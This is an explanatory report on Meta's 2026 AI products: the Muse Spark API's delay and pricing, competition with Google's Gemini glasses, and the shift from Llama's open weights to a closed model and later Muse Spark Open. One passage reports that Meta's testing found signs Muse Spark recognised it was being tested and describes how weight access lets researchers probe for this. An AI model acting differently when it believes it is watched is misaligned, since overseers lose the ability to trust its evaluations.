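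By then, Muse Spark had "mostly closed the intelligence gap," according to UploadVR's *Google Gemini Smart Glasses Launching In Fall To Take On Meta* (2026), which attributed Google's remaining advantage to its other products. Gemini could give spoken directions from Google Maps and, with an Android phone, operate other companies' apps. In a live demonstration, a Google manager asked the glasses for her usual coffee, and Gemini opened the delivery app DoorDash on her phone and prepared the order. Meta can't easily copy this control over apps because Google makes Android.

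The demonstration also showed a drawback of leaving out the screen. After Gemini edited a photo, the presenter checked the result on a smartwatch. A Display wearer can preview a photo in the lens before taking it and view it there afterward.

Google opened pre-orders on 12 November, according to Izadi (2026) in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*. Samsung engineered the glasses, which buyers could order in the United States and South Korea. Warby Parker offered three frames on its shop page, *Intelligent Eyewear Glasses & Sunglasses*.

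| | Meta Ray-Ban Display | Meta Glasses | Warby Parker glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $799 | $299 | $395 |
| Screen | Right lens only | None | None |
| Battery life, according to the maker | 6 hours | More than 8 hours | Up to 9 hours |
| US model, late June 2026 | Llama 4 | Muse Spark | Not yet on sale |
| US model, November 2026 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark | Gemini |
| Availability in November | On sale | On sale | Pre-order |

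Early reactions were good. The Gentle Monster models sold out within hours, while Warby Parker's were still available four days later (Matei, 2026, *Half of Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear lineup sold out within hours*). A quick sell-out means little unless we know how many pairs were on offer. Rutherford's reaction in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance* (2026) is more informative, because the journalist had been sceptical of smart glasses without screens and came away reconsidering.

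Meta still had a long head start. Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold seven million pairs in 2025, and EssilorLuxottica has almost 4,000 shops in the United States, compared with Warby Parker's roughly 270 across North America. Google opened orders in autumn as planned, but it is unclear whether any customer had received a pair by early December.

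## The promised developer access and its delay

Meta began putting Muse Spark on glasses on 12 May 2026, but most outside developers could not build with the model until 9 July. Meta had mentioned developer access at the April launch, and in early June it told Reuters that it hoped to open access that month. It missed that target, and the version developers got in July was the newer Muse Spark 1.1.

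### Why a closed model needs an API

Developers could use Llama 4 without Meta's servers. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many other companies also ran Llama models for their customers, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. When developers ran the model outside Meta's servers, Meta could not see their questions or the answers. Meta's own Llama API was only a preview, and each team could send Maverick ten requests a minute, according to Meta's *Rate limits* page. Teams that needed more could use another host or buy their own hardware.

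In April, Muse Spark offered no such alternatives. Fortune (2026) described it as "primarily an in-house tool for Meta". People could chat with it in Meta's app, but a company that wanted to use it to sort invoices or answer customers needed an API, which only Meta could provide.

An API also lets Meta set the price, choose the countries and decide how long each version stays available, which it never could with downloaded copies of Llama. A company that relies on an API has to adapt when the provider withdraws a version, whereas it could keep running the same Llama model for years if it had the weights.

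### From "coming soon" to "this month"

On 8 April Meta announced a private preview of the API for "select partners". Two days later Alexandr Wang wrote on X that the API "will be coming soon". He said developers were keen to try Muse Spark in their "agentic harnesses", the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task step by step. Neither announcement gave a date.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 June that Meta had repeatedly postponed the release. Meta had first planned to open the API at about the same time as it launched the model, according to *Meta's New AI Model in Limbo 2 Months After Release Pledge*, PYMNTS's summary of the Journal's article. Testing then revealed bugs, and Meta also needed to build new infrastructure. Meta delayed the release to May and then to June. As of 2 June, it had no scheduled launch date, according to Khanna's Reuters report, *Meta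 repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says*.

Other outlets disagreed about whether Meta or the Journal's sources had explained the delay. The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* says they gave no reason. The Miami Herald says they cited only bugs and infrastructure, not poor performance or a safety problem. The Herald's account fits PYMNTS's more detailed summary, so The Next Web was probably wrong on this point.

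None of these reports explains what the new infrastructure was. A public API generally needs things that a company's own apps can do without, such as keys for outside customers, per-customer token counts, billing, and limits that stop one customer from slowing down the rest. The glasses do not depend on a service for outside developers, which would explain how Meta could bring Muse Spark to them in May while the API was still unfinished.

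Meta responded to the Journal's report the same day. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was already testing the API with some early partners and was "looking forward to releasing it this month". Meta had announced the partner testing eight weeks earlier. "This month" was more specific than Wang's "soon", but Meta did not commit to a date.

News outlets made the statement sound firmer when they repeated it. PYMNTS wrote that Meta "plans to release it this month", and The Next Web concluded that Meta had said on record that the API would arrive in June. Readers of those articles could reasonably have expected a June launch, although Meta's own wording left room for a delay.

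The Next Web also argued, rightly, that the Journal and Meta did not flatly contradict each other, since a company can test a product with a few partners and hope to release it within weeks without having a launch date. But the Journal's account was the better guide to what happened next, because a developer who planned around "no scheduled launch date" would not have been surprised at the end of June.

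The API came out nine days after the end of the month Meta had given Reuters. Measured from the April plan that the Journal described, it was about three months late, but Meta had never announced that plan publicly.

The Next Web made a stronger criticism, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually offer an API on the day they launch a model. Developers who waited three months for Muse Spark would have seen several better models become available.

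The delay also postponed a source of income, because Meta could charge developers for every request, while consumers could use Muse Spark for free in the Meta AI app. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and the Journal's article questioned how soon that spending would bring in money.

### The opening on 9 July

The Meta Model API opened as a public preview for developers in the United States, who could sign up without Meta approving them as partners. Axios wrote that Meta had "followed through on a promise" (*Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version*, 2026). Meta had done so, but with a different model from the one developers had asked for in April. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a few days of early access, noted that Muse Spark 1.1 was the first Spark model with an API (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse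 Spark 1.1*). The April version was still missing in August, when Meta's *Models* page listed only 1.1 and 1.2.

Developers probably lost little from the delay, because many of them want a model for coding and long agentic tasks, and the April model was weak at both. Wang told Axios that these were "priority areas for us" in version 1.1.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes the main additions. The new version can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, four times as many as the April model. During a long job, it can shorten its record of earlier work while keeping the steps it will need later. It can also act as a main agent that plans the work and assigns parts of it to subagents, which work in parallel.

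Another addition is computer use, in which the model operates ordinary programs through a screen. The developer's software sends a screenshot, the model replies with a mouse or keyboard action, and the software carries it out and sends a new screenshot. Meta trained version 1.1 to write a short script when that is quicker than clicking, and to send several actions at a time. In one Meta demonstration, the model picks useful photos from a smartphone video of an object and uses them to list the object on Facebook Marketplace.

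Meta's evidence for better coding includes a small sample project with five deliberate bugs. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) reports that the model fixed all five, taking 7.6 turns on average, and that automatic tests checked the repairs. Meta built the project to teach developers how to use the API, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles large, untidy programs. Executives at the coding companies Replit and Cline and at Box, which stores business documents, praised the model, but Meta chose which comments to publish, and none includes a score.

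*Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Meta claimed Muse Spark 1.1 outperformed Google's latest Gemini and older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta did not say how it compared with those two companies' newest models. On one public coding leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.1 ranked behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Meta also reports that version 1.1 strongly resists prompt injections, which matters to developers who connect the model to email or company files.

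### How a developer uses the API

Meta's API accepts the request formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer with a program written for OpenAI's models can keep most of the code and change the web address, the secret key that identifies the account, and the model name. This makes it easy to try Muse Spark or to switch from it to a rival.

De Paola and colleagues give an example in which a traveller asks what to pack for three days in Reykjavik. The developer's program sends Meta the question and a description of two tools, Meta's own web search and a packing-list function in the program. The model searches for the weather forecast, then replies with a request to run the function with inputs such as rain and three days. The model cannot run the function itself, so the program runs it and sends back the list, which the model uses to write an answer. One question from the traveller therefore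 takes two requests to the API, and a long coding job can take dozens.

### What a request costs

Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Input is everything the developer sends, including instructions and documents, and output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning before the answer.

A request with 1,500 input tokens, or about two pages of text, and 300 output tokens costs:

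1,500 × $1.25 / 1,000,000 + 300 × $4.25 / 1,000,000 = $0.001875 + $0.001275 = $0.00315

That is about a third of a cent. New customers receive $20 in free credit (Varghese and Paul, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers*). That would cover roughly 6,300 requests of this size.

The 300 output tokens have to include any reasoning. If the model thinks for 2,000 tokens and then writes a 300-token answer, the output costs $0.009775 and the whole request about $0.0117. The credit then covers only about 1,700 requests, though the user may see the same answer. Developers can limit this cost by setting the model's reasoning effort, from "minimal" to "xhigh".

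Varghese and Paul place Muse Spark's price above that of OpenAI's entry-level GPT-5 mini and below that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mark Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing", and the price was low compared with Anthropic's larger models. But it was more than five times the median price of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, when many hosts competed to run that model. Muse Spark is far more capable than Maverick, so the higher price may be good value. In July, however, no other company could download Muse Spark and offer it for less.

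By September Meta had added two ways to pay less. The first is a lower price of $0.15 per million tokens for cached input, text that the API has recently processed and can reuse. This helps agents most, because they send much of the same material at every step. For example, if an agent sends the same 50,000 tokens in each of 20 requests, the million input tokens cost $1.25 at full price, but about $0.21 if Meta's servers reuse the material after the first request.

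Meta also offers a discount to customers who let it train its models on their requests and the model's answers. Meta introduced this "contributor" price with version 1.2, and it is $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Meta does not train on the data of customers who pay the standard price.

| Example request | Standard price | Requests for $20 | Contributor price | Requests for $20 |
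|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 input tokens, 300 output tokens | $0.0032 | 6,300 | $0.0002 | 95,000 |
| The same with 2,000 more tokens of reasoning | $0.0117 | 1,700 | $0.0006 | 33,000 |

For the first request, the standard price is 15 times the contributor price. A student with a hobby project may share data for that discount, but a hospital or law firm could hardly accept those terms. Developers who downloaded the Llama weights did not face this choice, because their data never reached Meta.

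### Access outside the United States

Developers in other countries waited about four more weeks. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 and its coding agent, Muse Code, on 5 August (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*). Meta said that both were available through the API "with expanded global access" (IT Edge News, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). This means that access had widened beyond the US, but developers can't tell from the phrase whether they can sign up in their own country.

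Meta added version 1.3 to the API on 2 September, the day it announced the model, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). By then Meta was releasing new models to developers at launch, as its rivals did. It still called the service a public preview that month, which usually means customers should expect changes.

Developers could later use the models through other companies too. Netlify, a web hosting company, offers its customers versions 1.1 to 1.3 and Muse Wonder without a separate key from Meta, according to *Meta Models Now Available in AI Gateway*. On 15 October Meta also released the weights of Muse Spark Open, so developers no longer needed Meta's API to use that model.

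### No access to the assistant on the glasses

The API gives developers access to the model but not to the Meta AI assistant. Developers cannot use it to change what happens when someone says "Hey Meta", add features to the assistant or read a wearer's conversations. The API features Meta lists include web search, image and video understanding, file storage and connections to the developer's own tools, none of which involves the glasses.

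Meta gives developers access to parts of the glasses through a separate product, the Wearables Device Access Toolkit, which it announced in September 2025. The toolkit lets a phone app take photos or receive video from the glasses and use their microphones and speakers. The app runs on the phone, according to Road to VR's *New Meta Developer Tool Enables Third-parties to Bring Apps*. In May 2026 Meta added a developer preview for the screen of Meta Ray-Ban Display, according to Allcom's *Meta Opens Ray-Ban Display Glasses to Third-Party Developers Through Wearables Toolkit* (2026).

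A developer could combine the two products, for example to build a museum's own guide for visitors with Meta glasses. The museum's phone app would use the toolkit to take a photo of a painting, send the photo and the visitor's question to Muse Spark through the API, and play the answer through the glasses. The museum could give the model its own catalogue and decide how the guide should speak. If each question cost a third of a cent, 20 questions from a visitor would cost the museum about seven cents.

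This guide would use the same family of models as Meta AI, but it would be the museum's product. It would work just as well with Gemini or Claude because, as UploadVR points out, the toolkit lets an app send pictures to any company's model. The app receives video from the glasses at no more than 720p, with less than a tenth of the pixels of a full-size photo, so small labels would be hard to read. When the toolkit entered public preview, developers could test such apps on their own glasses but could not yet release them to the public.

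Unlike people who use Meta AI on their glasses, developers specify the version of Muse Spark they want in every request. Varghese and Paul reported in July that Meta was expected to replace the remaining Llama models on its glasses with version 1.1, but Meta has not told owners whether it did.

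## From closed model to downloadable weights

Llama developers had their own copies of the model, whereas developers who use Meta's API can choose a version of Muse Spark but don't get a copy. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Muse Spark was the first AI model Meta had launched without open weights. Six months later Meta published weights again, but for a different version from the one it had announced for the glasses.

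### What Llama's licence allowed

The Llama 4 Community License let people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free. Companies could sell products built on it if the products displayed "Built with Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. An acceptable use policy banned military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. It also withheld the licence from people and companies based in the European Union, although Europeans could use products that others had built with Llama 4.

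Meta called Llama "open source", but many programmers dispute the label. They usually cite the Open Source Initiative (OSI), whose ten-point definition appears in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Two of the points forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. Llama 4's licence violates the first by excluding Europeans and the largest companies, and the second by banning whole kinds of work.

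Another objection is that Meta never published Llama's training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate them. Some models meet this standard, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2, but Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the data recipe that the OSI asks for.

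The critics are right that Llama was not truly open source, but for most developers that mattered much less than being able to download its weights.

### What outsiders lost in April

Developers could no longer run Meta's model themselves. At first they could not pay Meta to run it for them either, which is why Fortune called Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

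Outsiders also lost the ability to adapt Meta's model. A hospital with the Llama weights could train the model further on its own notes without sending them outside the building. With a closed model, outsiders can write instructions and supply documents, but they can't change the weights unless the maker offers that as a service.

The most serious loss may have been outsiders' ability to inspect the model, given what Meta's safety testing found. Researchers who have a model's weights can record the intermediate numbers it produces as it processes a prompt. They can look for a pattern that separates tests from ordinary requests, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Meta had searched Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that it recognised tests, but that method misses any recognition that doesn't appear in the writing. Outsiders could not examine the April model's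 internal activity because they didn't have its weights.

Open weights had also helped to expose the problem with Llama 4's scores, because anyone could test the Maverick that Meta had released and see how far it fell short of the unreleased version. With Muse Spark, outsiders had to trust that the model behind Meta's service was the one Meta had described. Meta had still not disclosed Muse Spark's size by 10 July, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*.

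*Life After Llama* reports concern among developers who had built projects on Llama. The software engineer Osmani sympathised with Meta's decision but wrote that for many people it "landed as a loss". Owners of the glasses lost nothing directly, because Meta had always chosen the model for them.

### Why Meta closed the model

Meta's plainest explanation came six months after the launch, when Alexandr Wang discussed why a different model, Muse Wonder, would stay closed. He said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). In a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg had already warned of new safety risks and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

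The safety argument is partly convincing for the April model. Meta had rated it high-risk for chemical and biological weapons and relied partly on filters in the product. Someone with the weights could run the model without those filters and train it to stop refusing. But in Meta's own tests, an open-weight model helped about as much with the same tasks, so keeping Muse Spark closed removed little of the danger. Safety is a better explanation for delaying the release, while Meta prepared a version that didn't need the filters, than for refusing it permanently.

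The revenue motive for closing the weights is mostly an inference, although a strong one. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the essay as one of the clearest statements of why Meta released its models. Two years later Meta opened a paid API and charged businesses for a model for the first time (Quartz, 2026). A seller has more control over the price if nobody else can host the same model. But Zuckerberg and Wang talked about how cheap the API was, and neither is on record as saying that Meta closed the weights to make money.

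The third suggested motive, again an outsider's interpretation, is competition. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta kept the model closed at launch to chase Anthropic and OpenAI. Keeping the design secret would also stop rivals from copying it. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that Meta was withholding the architecture and code.

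### The April hope and the October release

On launch day Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg went a little further on Threads, writing that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither statement named a model or a date, and "future versions" excluded Muse Spark itself, the model people were asking about. In the spring, people had decent reason to think the promise was empty, and the repeated delays to the API probably added to their doubts.

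On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no revenue limits or banned uses. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Constellation Research thought Meta had "read the room" because the cost of running AI had surged and companies wanted control over their models.

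Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, after nine weeks rather than a few, and the sceptics were wrong about future versions. By then Muse Spark 1.3 had been out for six weeks and the closed Muse Wonder for three days, so Meta had already surpassed the model it was giving away.

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that Muse Spark Open is the August model with extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without Meta's filters. Muse Spark Open did worse than version 1.3, and some observers suspected that this training had damaged it. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it more likely that the gap arose because Meta had started from 1.2, which was already weaker than 1.3, and the safety training had lowered its score by about one point on the Artificial Analysis index.

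The weights behind Meta's API remain closed, as the software company Mixpeek tells its customers, and Muse Spark Open is a separate release. Meta does not appear to have released the weights of the first Muse Spark, which it announced in April as the successor to Llama 4 on its glasses. Kitson counted Muse Spark Open as the second open model in the Muse series, after Glimmer, which leaves out the April model, and there is no sign that Meta has opened it since.

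### How Muse Spark Open uses 42 of its 816 billion parameters

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Like Maverick, the model is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain a small router and many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the highest-scoring ones and combines their results. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a subject such as law or chemistry, because each expert's role is learned during training.

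In Muse Spark Open, the router picks 8 experts out of 256, according to Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*. That is one in 32, or about 3%, yet 42 billion is about 5% of 816 billion. The difference comes from the parts that process every token, such as those that relate the words in a text to each other. A rough estimate of their size follows from two equations, if *s* stands for the parameters that always run and *e* for those in the experts, both in billions:

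s + e = 816

s + e/32 = 42

The solution is about 799 billion parameters in the experts and 17 billion that always run. (The second figure matches Maverick's active total by coincidence.) Each token therefore uses about 25 billion expert parameters plus the 17 billion that always run.

All the experts have to stay in memory, since the model may use any of them for the next token. The weights alone would fill 1,632 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 408 gigabytes at four bits, with some loss of precision. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives a practical minimum of 700 gigabytes of graphics memory even in a four-bit format. The extra is presumably for parts kept at higher precision and for the model's working memory during long tasks.

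That means a data-centre server or, in Meta's demonstration, two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes each. Meta gives the memory speed of the computers' M5 Ultra chip as 1.2 terabytes per second. At four bits, the active parameters for one token take up 21 gigabytes, so one chip could read them about 57 times a second. If every token needed all 816 billion parameters, it could read them only about three times a second. Real speeds will be lower, but the difference shows why a desktop computer can run such a large model.

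Few people could try it at first. Fernandez noted that, as of 21 October, Apple had not yet delivered Macs with that much memory and their final price was unknown. A developer with an ordinary computer would do better with Glimmer, whose four-bit weights take up about 15 gigabytes. Others can rent Muse Spark Open from hosting companies such as Together AI and Groq.

### The Muse Model License

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open. The table compares it with Llama 4's, using *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026).

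| | Llama 4 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Free for | Most users | Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software |
| Separate agreement needed by | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months |
| Required label | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
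| Banned uses include | Military, critical infrastructure | Military, critical infrastructure |

Lambert instead puts the limit at $20 million a month, which would be far more generous. A hosting company near either figure should check the licence itself.

The important change is the threshold in the second row. Llama's affected only a handful of giant rivals, while the new one affects fairly small hosting companies that compete with Meta's own API. According to Lambert, other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of what hosts earn. If Meta does the same, it can publish weights and still make money from them, so it has less reason to keep a model closed to protect revenue.

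Muse Spark Open isn't open source, for the same reasons Llama wasn't. Lambert adds that the terms cover the model's output and any models derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use that output to train something else. He expects many of them to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He may be right, but a company with a legal department can't rely on that prediction.

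Kitson links the release to the European Union's AI Act, which spares open-source models some of its documentation duties. Muse Spark Open may not qualify, because its licence restricts who may host the model and what people may do with it. The exemption also does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 42 billion active parameters passes that threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Meta has not said how many tokens it used.

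### The April model's size is still unknown

Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, compared with Maverick's 17 billion. By the rule of two operations per active parameter, it does about 84 billion operations per token, while Maverick does 34 billion. If Meta has moved the glasses to version 1.2 or 1.3, which share a base model, each token of an answer takes about 2.5 times as much computation as it did with Llama 4. Any gain in speed would then have to come from shorter reasoning or better servers.

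The figures don't show that the April model was about as large as the open one, or that Meta was wrong to call it "small". PyTorch says only that the open model shares its base with version 1.3, and doesn't connect it to the April model. Meta had said in April that it was developing larger models, and by August it could have moved to one of them under the same name. Later versions can take in far more text at once, so something changed, but a developer can extend that limit without making the model bigger.

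"Small and fast" is also a loose description. Meta's executives called the April model "optimized for speed rather than scale", according to Quartz, but gave no number or comparison. A model with 10 billion active parameters would fit that description, and so would one with 42 billion if Meta was comparing it with the much larger models it planned to build. "Small" could also refer to total parameters, active parameters or both.

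### How long Muse Spark Open led the American models

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model "to date", and on 15 October that was true. On JobBench, which tests agents on work tasks, Meta reported 61.8 for Muse Spark Open and 31.1 for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. Meta ran that comparison itself, but Lambert, who often criticises Meta's licences, also judged the model the strongest American one "by quite some margin".

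The claim depends on the word "US". Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists several Chinese models above it, including MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46 and GLM-5.3 at 45. Aleinikov reports that Muse Spark Open cost $0.84 per task on the index, compared with about $2 each for the leading Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, mainly because it produced about half as many tokens. In Meta's tests, it also came first at choosing and using software tools but trailed the Chinese models in coding, which it was built for.

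Its lead among American open models lasted three weeks. Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and Amazon released Ergo, with about a trillion parameters, on 1 December. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, describes Inkling 2 Small as the top American open model until Ergo replaced it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models on 3 December, using an Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time. Ergo scored 323, behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 at 368.

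Ergo is clearly stronger than Muse Spark Open, unless the harder version 5 of Artificial Analysis's ordinary index happens to suit Meta's model unusually well. Ergo scored 38 on version 5, one point below Muse Spark Open's 39, but Meta's model received that score in October, before Artificial Analysis introduced the new version. GLM-5.3 has scores on both versions, so the two models can be compared through it. It was six points ahead of Muse Spark Open in October, but Lambert roughly estimates its version 5 score as in the low 30s, several points behind Ergo.
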